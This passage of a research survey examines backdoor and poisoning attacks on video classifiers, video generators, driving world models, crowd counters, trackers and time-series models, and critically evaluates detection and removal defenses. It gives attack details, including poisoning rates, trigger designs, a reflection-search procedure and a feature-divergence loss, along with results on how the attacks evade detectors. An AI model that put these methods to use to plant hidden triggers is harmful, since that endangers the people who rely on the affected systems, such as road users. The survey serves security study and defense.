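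Image triggers worked better on a video generator. *BadAction* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attacked Astra, a model that continues a scene from a starting picture while the user steers the camera. The attack aimed to freeze the video regardless of the user's input. Putting a trigger into the starting picture worked 69.4% of the time with SIG, 63.2% with BadNets, 60.5% with Blend and 48.6% with WaNet. A reflection trigger, which two of the researchers behind the 2020 video paper had helped design for images, worked 26.4% of the time. A fixed sequence of four camera movements, with no change to the picture, worked 91.0% of the time.

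These rates required a powerful attacker, who controlled the fine-tuning and poisoned 37.5% of the data. The attacks also reduced video quality. A standard measure of the distance between real and generated videos, where lower is better, rose from 346 for the clean model to 759 with the camera trigger and 2,125 with SIG. Wu and colleagues describe the model's usefulness as preserved, but that description is too favorable because the distance more than doubled in both cases.

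The strongest result with little poisoned data concerns driving. A world model predicts how a scene will develop, and a separate planner uses the model's internal representation of that future to steer the car. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) uses a delivery rider in a yellow helmet as the trigger. The attack inserts the rider into the four frames that the model receives as input but leaves the next four, which it must predict, unchanged, so the model learns that this rider vanishes.

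| Share of training clips poisoned | Rider missing from all four predicted frames | Rider missing and planner drives on |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.8% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 86.2% |

(The figure of 86.2% appears twice by coincidence.) Even the clean model lost the rider in 18.8% of cases, so the backdoor added about 67 points at the lower poisoning rate. Shuai and colleagues report this baseline alongside the attack, but the text of the 2020 study doesn't include such a comparison.

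The training data need no false labels in the usual sense, because the frames to be predicted are genuine footage. Those frames become wrong only when the attacker adds a rider to the frames before them, and anyone watching the whole clip would see the rider disappear.

The trigger was also less specific than an attacker might want. At 5% poisoning, a rider in blue clothes vanished 34.2% of the time and a yellow bicycle 39.9%. The researchers tested one driving system with one kind of trigger. They scored the planned path without letting the car drive it, so the rates measure dangerous plans rather than collisions.

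## What it means for an attack to resist defenses

In the abstract of their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues describe the video attack as resistant to state-of-the-art defense and detection methods. In the conclusion they add "to some extent", which fits their experiments better. Of the three defenses they tried, one removed almost all the poisoned videos, one lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 26 percentage points, and only one failed outright.

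An attack can resist defenses in three senses. People who inspect the poisoned data may notice nothing wrong. An automatic detector may fail to flag the training data, the finished model or an input that carries the trigger. The backdoor may also persist despite a defender's attempts to remove it or to keep the model from learning it. An attack that succeeds in one sense may fail in the others.

### What a person would notice

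The optimised trigger is a visible square, and Zhao and colleagues report no test of whether reviewers would overlook it. Li and colleagues, who designed the faint frequency trigger, measured visibility with image-quality scores instead of asking viewers. These scores depend heavily on which part of the frame is measured. The worst-affected part is probably closer to what a viewer would notice, and there a white BadNets square has a structural similarity of only 0.173, far below the frequency trigger. Averaged over the whole frame, the square appears slightly better hidden, at 0.987 against 0.983, because it covers only about 0.9% of the frame and leaves the rest untouched.

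However, a defender can still discover wrong labels when the trigger is faint. Li's team moved about 1,900 videos from other classes into the target class, so anyone who compares the clips with their labels will soon find a mistake. A defender could also notice the attack by counting the videos in each class, because the target class ends up about twenty times as large as a typical class. The 2020 attack has a conspicuous trigger, but its labels are correct and its class sizes are normal.

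### Filtering the training data

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a filter for defenders who hold the training data. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the features $R(x_i)$ that it computes for each example in a class. Then the defender subtracts the class average $\bar{R}$, finds the direction $v$ along which the features vary most, and gives each example the score

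$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar{R})\cdot v\big)^2.$$

If the network responds strongly to a trigger, the poisoned examples should lie far from the clean ones in this direction and score highly. The defender deletes the highest-scoring examples and retrains from scratch. Tran and colleagues delete 1.5 times as many examples as the defender thinks an attacker could have poisoned.

They also prove when the method can separate the two groups. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, which must be below one half, and suppose that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. Separation is possible if the squared distance between the two averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. This condition requires a distance of about $11\sigma$ when 5% of the class is poisoned, but only about $4.5\sigma$ when 30% is. This works against a clean-label attacker on a dataset such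 as UCF-101, who has to poison a large share of a small class to get even 30 videos into the training set.

Zhao and colleagues applied the filter to an I3D model whose target class had 71 clean and 30 altered videos.

| What the 30 altered videos contained | Removed | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and noise | 28 | 2 |
| Trigger only | 29 | 1 |
| Noise only | 12 | 18 |

The totals suggest that the filter deleted exactly 30 videos each time. Deleting 30 of the 101 at random would remove about nine altered ones, so the filter did only slightly better than chance on videos with noise alone. The trigger is what makes the poisoned videos detectable. Zhao and colleagues think their attack pushes poisoned and clean videos far apart in the network's features. If so, the separation that makes the trigger effective also makes the poisoned videos easy to filter out.

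Correct labels therefore did not protect the attack, although Tran's team had designed the filter with mislabelled examples in mind. Other clean-label attacks can escape the filter. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes one on images, in which the poisoned examples have features close to those of clean ones. The paper's test restricted the filter to the poisoned class and let it flag 135 images, more than the 100 that were poisoned. For most pairs of classes, the filter found none of the poisoned images, whereas a random selection would have found about 15.

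The filter would also discard many clean videos from UCF-101. Under Tran's rule, a defender who allows for 30 poisoned videos and doesn't know the target class would have to delete 45 videos from each of the 101 classes, which is nearly half of the training set. On CIFAR-10, allowing for 250 poisoned images means deleting 7.5% of each class. Zhao and colleagues report results only for the target class, so it is unknown how much filtering every class would reduce clean accuracy.

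### Would two surviving videos be enough?

Zhao and colleagues respond to their result by noting that the attack still succeeds more than 40% of the time with less than 1% of the data poisoned. But the 30 videos were only 0.3% of the dataset to begin with, so this does not show that the attack would still work after filtering.

After filtering, the target class would have 71 videos, two of them poisoned. That is 2.8% of the class and about 0.02% of the dataset. On the paper's poisoning curve, the ASR is above 60% when 20% of the class is poisoned and drops steeply below that. The text gives no ASR for two poisoned videos. If the ASR rose linearly from zero with no poisoning to 60% at 20% poisoning, it would be about 8% here, but this is a rough estimate because the real curve may not be linear.

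The curve also may not start at zero, because the trigger may fool some clean models. If the ASR stayed high with two poisoned videos, much of it would probably come from the trigger's effect at test time, and the filter would still have removed most of the learned backdoor. Retraining the model once on the filtered data would have settled this, but Zhao and colleagues do not report the ASR after retraining.

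### Looking for a backdoor in the finished model

A defender who receives only a trained model cannot filter its training data. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, describes how this defender can reconstruct possible triggers. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign other inputs to that class. Wang and colleagues assume that a backdoor makes this pattern unusually small for the target class. The defender measures how far each class's pattern size is from the median size, then divides this distance by the median of all such distances. The result is the anomaly index, and a value above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

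The backdoored I3D model scored below 2. Zhao and colleagues explain that the reconstructed patterns affect the model's features in much the same way as their trigger, so no class stands out. This is plausible because they had computed the trigger with a similar search on a clean model. If such a search finds a small effective pattern for any class, the target class is not unusual.

But the search may also have worked badly on video. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues would have needed a video model with an ordinary backdoor that Neural Cleanse does flag. They had no such model from the same experiments, because their fixed square never produced a working backdoor on UCF-101, but Li's team later had several.

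Neural Cleanse can be run on video, but it takes a lot of computation. For a still image, the defender has to find a pattern of about 150,000 values, and for a 32-frame clip, 4.8 million. Hammoud and colleagues did not run it because they consider it too computationally demanding for video. However, Zhao and colleagues had already run it on I3D, and Li's team ran it too, though only on the first ten classes of UCF-101.

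Zhao and colleagues needed 2,000 steps to compute one trigger. If a defender needed as many for each class, searching all 101 classes would take 202,000 steps. Searching for one pattern that repeats in every frame would cut the number of values by a factor of 32, but each step would still run the whole video network. A real defender couldn't use Li's shortcut, because they wouldn't know that the target class was among the first ten.

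### Two more detectors, and results that conflict

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a defense that, like spectral signatures, examines the training data. The defender takes the activations of a network's last hidden layer for all examples with a given label, compresses them to fewer dimensions and divides them into two clusters. The algorithm always returns two clusters, so the defender has to check whether they are distinct. If they are, the defender treats the smaller one as poison, assuming that the attacker has poisoned less than half of the class.

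STRIP examines inputs while the model is in use. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, superimpose various other images on an incoming image and observe the predictions. An ordinary image loses much of its content in this process, so the predictions vary. An image with a strong trigger keeps producing the target class. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends the test beyond images, again using Shannon entropy to measure how much the predictions vary:

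$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$. Low entropy suggests a trigger.

Li's team tested all three detectors on SlowFast models trained on UCF-101. They set STRIP to flag 15% of clean videos by mistake, so a detector that guessed at random at the same rate would also flag 15% of videos with a trigger.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse index | Flagged by STRIP | Flagged by activation clustering |
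|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 134.1 | 93.5% | 0.0% |
| Blend | 173.1 | 96.8% | 0.0% |
| SIG | 269.2 | 98.8% | 34.9% |
| WaNet | 166.7 | 24.5% | 22.3% |
| FTrojan | 3.4 | 24.9% | 0.0% |
| Li's frequency trigger | 0.1 | 25.7% | 0.0% |

The first column shows that Neural Cleanse can find a plain patch in a video model, a check that the 2020 paper lacked. The indices are very large mostly because Li's team computed them from one divided by the size of each pattern. If the target class needs a pattern of size 2 and nine other classes need sizes from 40 to 80 in steps of 5, the target class's index is 4.4 when computed from the sizes themselves and about 133 when computed from their reciprocals. Both are well above 2, but an index of 134.1 does not mean that the patch was thirty times easier to find.

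Li and colleagues also tried PT-RED and TABOR, two relatives of Neural Cleanse, and write that all three methods detected every attack except their own. This slightly overstates the result, because TABOR gave FTrojan an index of 1.9, just below the detection threshold of 2. They also note that STRIP easily caught the conspicuous triggers but not the fainter ones, which include those of WaNet, FTrojan and their own attack.

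The result Li's team got for activation clustering on the BadNets patch appears to directly contradict Hammoud's. Hammoud and colleagues caught 33.8% of the samples with the patch, 34.2% with SIG and 34.1% with FTrojan, while wrongly flagging 13% to 15% of clean samples. They caught none with frame lag or motion blur. Li's team caught none with the patch or FTrojan.

Much of the difference may come from the proportions of clean and poisoned data. Activation clustering assumes that poisoned data is the minority, but in Li's target class, poisoned videos outnumber clean ones by almost twenty to one. If the method had separated the two groups perfectly, it would have flagged the clean videos and kept all the poisoned ones. The separation was probably imperfect, since the false-positive rate for the patch was only 9.8%, but a detection rate of zero is still poor evidence that the trigger is hard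 to detect. Hammoud's team used a different version of the method that compared a suspect set with clean test videos.

Subtle triggers are a problem for the method on images too. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, where the features of clean and poisoned images overlap too much.

None of the three video papers reports testing activation clustering against the 2020 attack. The defense might work well, because only 30% of the class is poisoned and spectral signatures had little trouble separating the poisoned videos from the clean ones. But one of Chen's ways of judging a suspicious cluster would fail. The defender trains a new model without the cluster and checks whether that model assigns the removed examples to a different class. Poisoned videos labelled as applying eye makeup do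 show people applying eye makeup, so the new model would mostly assign them to that class, even with the trigger square in the corner.

The two later teams also disagree about whether STRIP detects FTrojan. Hammoud and colleagues found that it does, while Li's team caught only a quarter of the videos containing the trigger. Li's version changed the frames only slightly and had a lower ASR (83.4% against 99.3% for Hammoud's), so blending in other videos may have obscured it more easily. STRIP also missed Hammoud's glitches, which produced entropies similar to those of clean videos. This makes sense for motion blur, since a blurred clip mixed with a sharp one no longer looks uniformly blurred.

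### Preventing or removing the backdoor

Data augmentation, such as randomly sampling, cropping or rotating frames during training, can cut off or distort a trigger. When Zhao and colleagues used it, the attack success rate on UCF-101 fell from 82.2% to 56.3%. The attack still succeeded more than half the time, so it does resist augmentation, though this defense takes little effort and is common practice anyway.

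"Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models" also says that an attacker can easily get around augmentation by poisoning more videos. This fits poorly with the paper's own results, in which the attack worked best with 30% of the target class poisoned and eventually weakened at larger shares. Augmentation might raise the best share, because it leaves fewer training clips with an intact trigger, but the paper tested different shares only without augmentation. The attacker could also copy the trigger into all four corners of the frame, as Turner's team had done for images.

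A defender can try to repair a trained model by pruning it, which means removing neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs in the hope that only the backdoor uses them. On Kinetics-Sounds, Hammoud and colleagues pruned until clean accuracy fell to chance, but the ASR remained very high. The backdoor in these models evidently did not depend on neurons that are mostly inactive on clean videos.

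Li's team had mixed results when they pruned 10% of the neurons in one layer of SlowFast. They also tried unlearning, the repair method that accompanies Neural Cleanse. The defender adds a reconstructed trigger to some clean videos, keeps the correct labels and continues training, so the model learns to ignore the trigger. The table gives the ASR on UCF-101.

| Trigger | No defense | After pruning | After unlearning |
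|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.6% | 61.7% | 49.3% |
| Blend | 99.4% | 92.9% | 84.9% |
| SIG | 99.9% | 96.8% | 22.9% |
| WaNet | 95.3% | 89.7% | 1.1% |
| FTrojan | 83.4% | 8.0% | 0.7% |
| Li's frequency trigger | 97.9% | 86.8% | 97.9% |

Unlearning worked very well on WaNet, one of the triggers that STRIP had largely missed, so a trigger that escapes a detector can still be easy to remove. For Li's own trigger, the ASR and clean accuracy after unlearning are identical to the undefended model's. Further training would normally change at least one of them slightly, so perhaps the team had no usable reconstruction of the trigger and left the model unchanged.

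A third method, DBD, changes the training process. It lowered clean accuracy to between 22% and 47% and left the ASR above 97% for four of the six triggers. However, Li and colleagues simplified DBD to save computing time and dropped its last stage, in which the network trains further on the examples it classifies as trustworthy, so the result applies more to their version than to the original.

### What a failed image defense says about video

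These failures show that a defender can't rely on an image defense with its usual settings to stop every attack on video. Li's team mostly used the settings the original papers recommend for images. Defenses tuned for video might do better, and a different mixture of clean and poisoned data could entirely change the result for activation clustering.

These results also don't show that the defenses failed because the data was video. Li and colleagues attribute their attack's success to its spread over time, because image defenses examine frames separately. But STRIP missed WaNet and FTrojan, which alter each frame on its own, about as often as it missed Li and colleagues' attack, so a faint trigger was apparently enough to evade it. According to Abbasi and colleagues, many classical defenses work against a fixed patch on still images but struggle when the trigger changes with the input, so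 some of these methods would probably have failed on still images too.

The Neural Cleanse results better support Li's explanation, because Neural Cleanse flagged all five image triggers and missed only the trigger that extends through time. A useful control would be an equally faint frequency pattern repeated identically in every frame. If Neural Cleanse flagged that pattern but missed the original, the difference would have to come from how the trigger changes over time.

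Spectral signatures, an image defense, worked against the 2020 attack without any adaptation to video, so image defenses don't always fail on video. Neither later team reports testing them on a video classifier. Most of the target class was poisoned in both teams' experiments, so the method's assumption that the poison is a minority would have failed there too.

### Defenses designed for video

Nobody appears to have published a defense designed for backdoored video classifiers. In 2023, Li and colleagues wrote that no feasible defense existed for complex triggers on complicated datasets. They considered UNICORN, which searches for triggers in transformed versions of the input, such as its frequency representation, but found that it required too much computation for video.

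Xie, Yan and Hong argue in *Stealthy 3D Poisoning Attack on Video Recognition Models* that triggers added frame by frame can make a clip inconsistent over time, and that a defender could use this inconsistency to detect the triggers. They describe this as a weakness of earlier attacks and propose a new attack to overcome it.

The closest thing to a video-specific backdoor detector is one designed for test-time attacks. *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2024) tests it on four attacks against four action-recognition models and reports an average AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.645 for the best earlier detector. (The AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random attacked video as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The optimised backdoor trigger may partly work as a test-time adversarial pattern, so this detector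 might catch it, but the published comparison does not include backdoors.

For other video tasks, researchers have mostly borrowed defenses as well. Zhang and colleagues tried five on their backdoored SAM2 segmentation model, including pruning, STRIP and spectral signatures. They also fine-tuned it for ten epochs on clean data equal in size to 1–10% of the original dataset. None of the five substantially weakened the backdoor.

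Wu and colleagues tested two detectors from image generation on their video generator, using 100 backdoored and 100 clean samples. T2IShield detected 50 of the backdoored samples, and its 98.0% precision implies one false alarm. UFID detected 18, with five false alarms. *BadVideo* (2025), which presents an attack on text-to-video models, tested a defense that used a multimodal language model to check the frames for content not requested in the prompt. It flagged 9 of 50 backdoored videos and 11 of 50 clean ones.

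## Natural-looking triggers and tasks beyond classification

The square in the 2020 video attack works because the model associates it with the target class, but anyone who watches the clip can see it. Two of that paper's authors, Xingjun Ma and James Bailey, also worked on *Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020), which instead uses faint reflections like those in a photograph taken through a window. A reviewer might see the reflection and still accept the picture.

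In 2022 Ma also worked on attacks against models that count crowds, follow an object through a video or classify time series. Little of this is Fudan work. The reflection paper comes from Beihang University, Peng Cheng Laboratory, Deakin (where Ma then was) and Melbourne. Ma is the only Fudan author on the other three, whose first authors were at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen, and Melbourne. (The Jiangs and Lis on these papers are not Yu-Gang Jiang and Yige Li.)

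### Reflections in glass

A camera pointed at a window records the scene behind the glass plus some light from objects in front of it. If $x$ is the clean picture and $x_R$ the photograph that supplies the reflection, the poisoned picture is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + x_R \otimes k,$$

where $\otimes$ is convolution and the kernel $k$ determines how the photograph changes before the attacker adds it. Liu and colleagues use three kinds of kernel. For a reflection as sharp as the scene, $k$ is a single number between 0.05 and 0.4. At 0.2, a reflected pixel of 200 raises a value of 100 underneath it to 140. For a reflection that is out of focus, $k$ blurs the photograph. Thick glass reflects light from both of its surfaces, so the third kernel produces two dimmed copies, 3 to 8 pixels apart.

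Photographs differ in how well they work as reflections, so the attacker searches for good ones.

1. Take 5,000 photographs from a public collection and pick 200 at random.
2. Add each one to a different training image and train a model on the result.
3. Score each photograph by how many validation images from other classes the model assigns to the target class when that photograph is the reflection.
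4. Give every unused photograph the median score, so that it has a chance in the next round. Keep the 200 with the highest scores and repeat from step 2.

The search found effective reflections within nine rounds. Liu and colleagues ran it on one set of German traffic signs (GTSRB) and reused the same 200 photographs everywhere else, so the attacker doesn't need the victim's data to prepare the trigger. The universal adversarial trigger, by contrast, requires a model trained on that data. The reflection attack also needs no enhancing perturbation.

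In this clean-label attack, the attacker adds reflections to 20% of the images in the target class. The table compares it with Turner's clean-label attack. All the models are ResNet-34, and the numbers of poisoned images are calculated from the published percentages.

| Dataset | Classes | Poisoned images (share of training set) | Clean accuracy | ASR, reflections | ASR, Turner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
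| GTSRB | 13 | about 151 (3.16%) | 87.40% → 86.30% | 91.67% | 78.03% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 11 | about 82 (2.31%) | 99.89% → 99.51% | 85.70% | 46.25% |
| Chinese traffic signs | 22 | about 18 (0.91%) | 97.11% → 95.01% | 91.70% | 63.63% |
| PubFig (faces) | 60 | about 30 (0.57%) | 91.31% → 91.12% | 81.30% | 78.67% |
| ImageNet subset | 12 | about 406 (3.27%) | 91.78% → 90.32% | 82.11% | 55.38% |

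The last column counts against the 2020 video paper's argument that such attacks are likely to fail with high resolution, many classes and few examples. PubFig has all three, with pictures of 300 by 300 pixels, yet Turner's attack succeeded 78.67% of the time with about 30 poisoned images. It also cut clean accuracy to 78.50%, which a user would probably notice. Those conditions were not enough to make the attack fail on still images of faces, whatever made it fail on UCF-101.

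The success rates may be slightly inflated, because Liu and colleagues apparently include test images that already belong to the target class. That class makes up about 11.6% of the Belgian training set and 16.4% of the ImageNet subset. Their BadNets baseline had success rates close to those shares, 11.40% and 15.77%, which suggests that it had no effect on these two datasets. Leaving out the target class would lower the reflection attack's rates there by only two to four points.

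In the experiment on Chinese signs, the attacker puts one reflection into each of about 18 training images but draws from all 200 selected reflections at test time. The model therefore responded to many reflections it had never seen in training, and probably learned to associate reflections in general with the target class. If so, a reflection from a real shop window could trigger the backdoor by accident. Liu and colleagues report no test with reflections from outside their selected set.

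They did test several defenses. Neural Cleanse gave an anomaly index below 2 on all five datasets. Fine-tuning on clean data cut the success rate of Turner's attack from 78.3% to 20% after one pass, while the reflection attack stayed above 60% after 15. But they fine-tuned only the last layer, which leaves most of what the model has learned in place. Pruning also hurt the reflection attack less than the other attacks, until 80% of the neurons had been removed.

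A defender who knows the trigger can run software that removes reflections from the training images. This lowered the attack's success rate only from 91.67% to 85.01% on GTSRB, but from 82.11% to 36.93% on the ImageNet subset. Liu and colleagues suggest making the reflections stronger, which would also make them easier to see.

### Changing a count

A classifier picks from a fixed list of classes, so an attacker can choose one as the target. *Backdoor Attacks on Crowd Counting* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) instead attacks models that estimate how many people are in a picture. These models output a density map, an array the size of the picture with a small bump at each head. The values in each bump add up to one, so the sum of the whole map is the count.

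The attacker chooses a ratio $\rho$ of the false count to the true count. With $\rho = 0.2$ and 200 people in the picture, the model should output 40. To train this behavior, the attacker blends a picture of rain, snow or light into some of the training images, at 30% strength, and alters the file that lists head positions. For a ratio below 1, the attacker randomly deletes heads until a share $\rho$ remains. (The paper's equation makes $\rho$ the share deleted, but its results fit the share kept.) For a ratio between 1 and 2, the attacker adds false heads near real ones, and for larger ratios, multiplies the density map by $\rho$.

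Sun and colleagues measure success by the average ratio of predicted to true count, which should be near $\rho$ with the trigger and near 1 without it. The printed formula for triggered images also divides by $\rho$, but the results make sense only without that step. The table gives this average on images with the rain trigger for five counting models trained on a set of Shanghai street scenes. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training images in every row except the first.

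| Training | CSRNet | BayesianCC | CAN | SFANet | KDMG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Rain with correct counts | 1.05 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Rain, target ratio 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Rain, target ratio 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Rain, target ratio 1.2 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| Rain, target ratio 3 | 2.54 | 2.56 | 3.05 | 3.03 | 2.48 |

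Without the trigger, the backdoored models' average mostly stayed close to 1, though SFANet's rose to 1.23 in the run with a target of 3.

The first row gives the trigger's effect on a clean model, which the video paper does not report. It shows that the large changes come from poisoning. Rain alone, however, makes a clean CSRNet overcount by 25%, so an attacker who wants a ratio of 1.2 from that model hardly needs a backdoor, and the poisoned version reached only 1.13.

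In the second row, the training images included rain but had correct counts, and the models learned to ignore the rain. A clean-label attack on a classifier can work because the attacker picks examples whose correct label is already the target class. In counting, the correct label is always the true count, so an attacker who wants the model to output a fixed proportion of it, such as a fifth, has to falsify some of the annotations.

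Small patches also failed, because a patch changed the density map only near itself, whereas a few pixels can decide a classifier's single answer. Rain and snow worked better than the light pattern, and Sun and colleagues attribute this to the many scattered points in rain and snow. The natural look was therefore partly a convenience, since the attack needed a dense pattern across the whole image and weather provides one.

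Pruning could undo the attack only by making the model inaccurate on clean pictures. When it brought the model's count on triggered pictures back to 0.95 times the true count, the count on clean pictures rose to 1.83 times the true count.

### Losing a tracked object

A tracker receives an object's position in the first frame of a video and has to find the object in later frames. *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack meant to make the tracker lose the object. Any wrong location will do, so the attack has no target class or target number.

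They first tried the obvious approach of flipping the labels that tell the tracker which candidate boxes contain the object. This worked on an older tracker, SiamFC, but barely affected a newer one, SiamFC++. The newer network gave similar internal features to frames with and without the trigger, so they attacked the features directly. If $b$ is the part of the network that extracts features and $G$ adds the trigger, the attacker alternates between ordinary training and maximising

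$$\mathcal{L}_f = \|b(x) - b(G(x))\|_1 + \|b(z) - b(G(z))\|_1,$$

where $z$ is the picture of the object from the first frame and $x$ the region in which the tracker searches for it. This requires control of the training process. The trigger is a plain black-and-white square that covers about 1% of the search area. The table gives a score for how well the predicted boxes overlap the true ones, on the OTB100 videos.

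| Tracker | Clean model, no trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Trigger in first frame only | Trigger in first 10% of frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamFC | 58.93 | 57.82 | 10.20 | 6.49 |
| SiamRPN++ | 63.18 | 55.72 | 12.75 | 6.79 |
| SiamFC++ | 64.13 | 62.73 | 18.78 | 10.65 |

One altered frame was enough because these trackers keep comparing later frames with the first. Adding the same square to the first frame lowered clean trackers' scores by less than five points. Li and colleagues also printed the trigger, stuck it on an iPad and on a person, and filmed both. The backdoored tracker drew boxes that were far too small, and in the iPad video it eventually followed the wrong object. Li and colleagues point out that the 2020 video attack puts its trigger into every frame and that its designers tested it only on digital files.

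### Time series

In *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (2022), Jiang, Ma and colleagues attacked classifiers of signals such as heartbeats, power consumption and hand movements. They argue that time series are harder to attack than images because they have fewer values, which makes a fixed pattern more noticeable and less effective. Zhao and colleagues had argued that video is harder to attack than images because it has more values. Both could be true, since a small trigger can have little effect on a network processing millions of pixels but still be obvious to a person looking at a short curve. But neither paper varies the number of values while holding everything else constant.

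They solve this with a second network, the generator, which produces a different trigger for each signal. They train a classifier on clean data for 20 passes and then alternate two steps. The generator learns to alter signals so that the classifier assigns them to the target class, and the classifier learns from a dataset in which 10% of the signals carry these triggers and the target label. The trigger changes a signal by at most 10% of its range. The paper describes the method as a GAN that makes realistic signals, but the printed training procedure has no discriminator or other term that rewards realism.

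Across 13 datasets and three types of classifier, the attack succeeded at least 94.5% of the time when the attacker controlled training. When the attacker could only poison the data, its success rate averaged 81.6%. Two simpler attacks, which overwrite part of the signal with extreme values, reached 42% to 62%. A third simpler attack, which adds the same power-line noise to every signal, reached 64% to 81%.

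These rates are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give a baseline. The generator is trained to fool a classifier, as the video trigger is, so some of its triggers might also fool a clean model. Eight of the datasets also have only two classes, and on one of them, KickvsPunch, the clean models were only 51% to 54% accurate, little better than guessing. A model that guesses assigns about half of the other class to the target class without any trigger, so the attack may account for only about 25 points of the 75% to 77% success rates with poisoned data alone.

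The defense results are odd for the same reason. Jiang and colleagues report that one pruning method reduced the success rate of the two extreme-value attacks to below 2% on every dataset, including KickvsPunch, with hardly any loss of accuracy. A model that guesses could have a success rate that low only if it almost never predicted the target class. The success rate of Jiang and colleagues' own attack fell by less than 10 points under each of three defenses.

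Later attacks by other researchers extend the idea from classification to forecasting. *BadTime* (2025) presents one against long-term forecasts of several variables at once.

### What the papers mean by "stealthy"

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) distinguishes between the traces a backdoor can leave in the input, in the features the model computes from it, and in the model's parameters. The four attack papers mostly measure traces in the input, or else use "stealthy" to mean that the model works normally until the trigger appears.

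| Study | Labels | Who trains the model | Main evidence of stealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Correct | Victim | Pixel differences and maps of the model's attention |
| Sun and colleagues | Altered | Victim | Correct counts on clean pictures |
| Li and colleagues | Correct | Attacker | Normal tracking on clean videos |
| Jiang and colleagues | Changed | Attacker or victim | Trigger averaging 2.1% of the signal's range |

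Li and colleagues explain their choice by noting that a customer who downloads a finished tracker never sees the training data, so the trigger's appearance matters less than good performance on ordinary videos. By that standard, one of their attacks is not very stealthy, because the backdoored SiamRPN++ lost more than seven points on clean OTB100 videos and 13 on a second dataset. Sun and colleagues have less reason to neglect appearance, because their victim holds the training images and could notice both the rain and the missing heads.

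Pixel differences are a weak measure of whether a picture looks natural. Liu and colleagues found a mean squared error of 75.30 for reflections, 273.73 for Turner's attack and 201.55 for SIG, which adds a wave pattern. The figure for SIG depends almost entirely on the wave's chosen amplitude. A wave of amplitude $\Delta$ has a mean squared error of $\Delta^2/2$, which is 200 for the amplitude of 20 that they used. An amplitude of 12 would give 72, below the figure for reflections, though the attack might then succeed less often. Among the reflections, the double image from thick glass had the largest error, although real windows produce it.

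The most direct test came from Nguyen and Tran (2021), whose competing attack, WaNet, warps the picture slightly. They asked 40 people, after some training, to judge whether traffic-sign images were genuine.

| Mistake | Patch | Blend | SIG | Reflection | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images accepted as genuine | 8.7% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 38.6% |
| Genuine images judged altered | 6.1% | 10.1% | 2.6% | 13.1% | 17.4% |

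People correctly identified almost every image with an artificial reflection as altered, and they were less reliable with images that had a plain patch. This is strong evidence that the reflections are visible, but weaker evidence that they would arouse suspicion, because the participants knew that some images were altered. A reviewer who is only checking labels might not find a reflection suspicious. In the reflection test, participants also mistook 13.1% of genuine images for altered ones, which suggests that the two are sometimes hard to tell apart.

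A trigger that people overlook can still stand out in the model's internal features. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) lists WaNet among the attacks that produce prominent backdoor features, and reports that defenses work better against such attacks. The tracking attack deliberately trains the network to give triggered frames very different features from clean ones. That could make the attack easy to detect, but a customer who has only the finished tracker would first need some frames with the trigger.

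## What the group's defenses took from its attacks

Xingjun Ma worked on the video, reflection, crowd-counting, tracking and time-series attacks. Between January 2021 and May 2023, he and various colleagues also published four defenses. It would be natural if the attacks had taught them how to defend, but the papers support this less than the overlap in authors suggests. (Yige Li is the first author of three of the defenses. Other people named Li led the frequency attack on video and the tracking attack.)

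### Copying attention from a fine-tuned teacher

Yige Li and colleagues, who worked at Xidian, Melbourne, Ant Group, the University of Illinois and Deakin, designed Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) for a customer who has received a backdoored model and has some clean training examples. The main experiments use 5% as many examples as the original training set. The obvious repair is to fine-tune the model on the clean examples in the hope of removing its response to the trigger. NAD starts with this fine-tuning and adds a second step.

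1. Fine-tune a copy of the backdoored model on the clean examples. This copy is the teacher.
2. Train the original backdoored model, the student, on the same examples. Reward it both for correct labels and for responding to the same parts of each image as the teacher.

The method assumes that a backdoored network concentrates its response on the trigger, and that fine-tuning has already weakened this response in the teacher. Each layer of the network produces many channels, and each channel $F_i$ is a grid of responses to different parts of the image. An attention map combines them into one grid,

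$$A(F) = \sum_i |F_i|^2,$$

and the student minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \beta \sum_l \left\| \frac{A(F_T^l)}{\|A(F_T^l)\|_2} - \frac{A(F_S^l)}{\|A(F_S^l)\|_2} \right\|_2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $F_T^l$ and $F_S^l$ are the outputs of the teacher and student at layer $l$, and $\beta$ sets how closely the student's outputs must match the teacher's.

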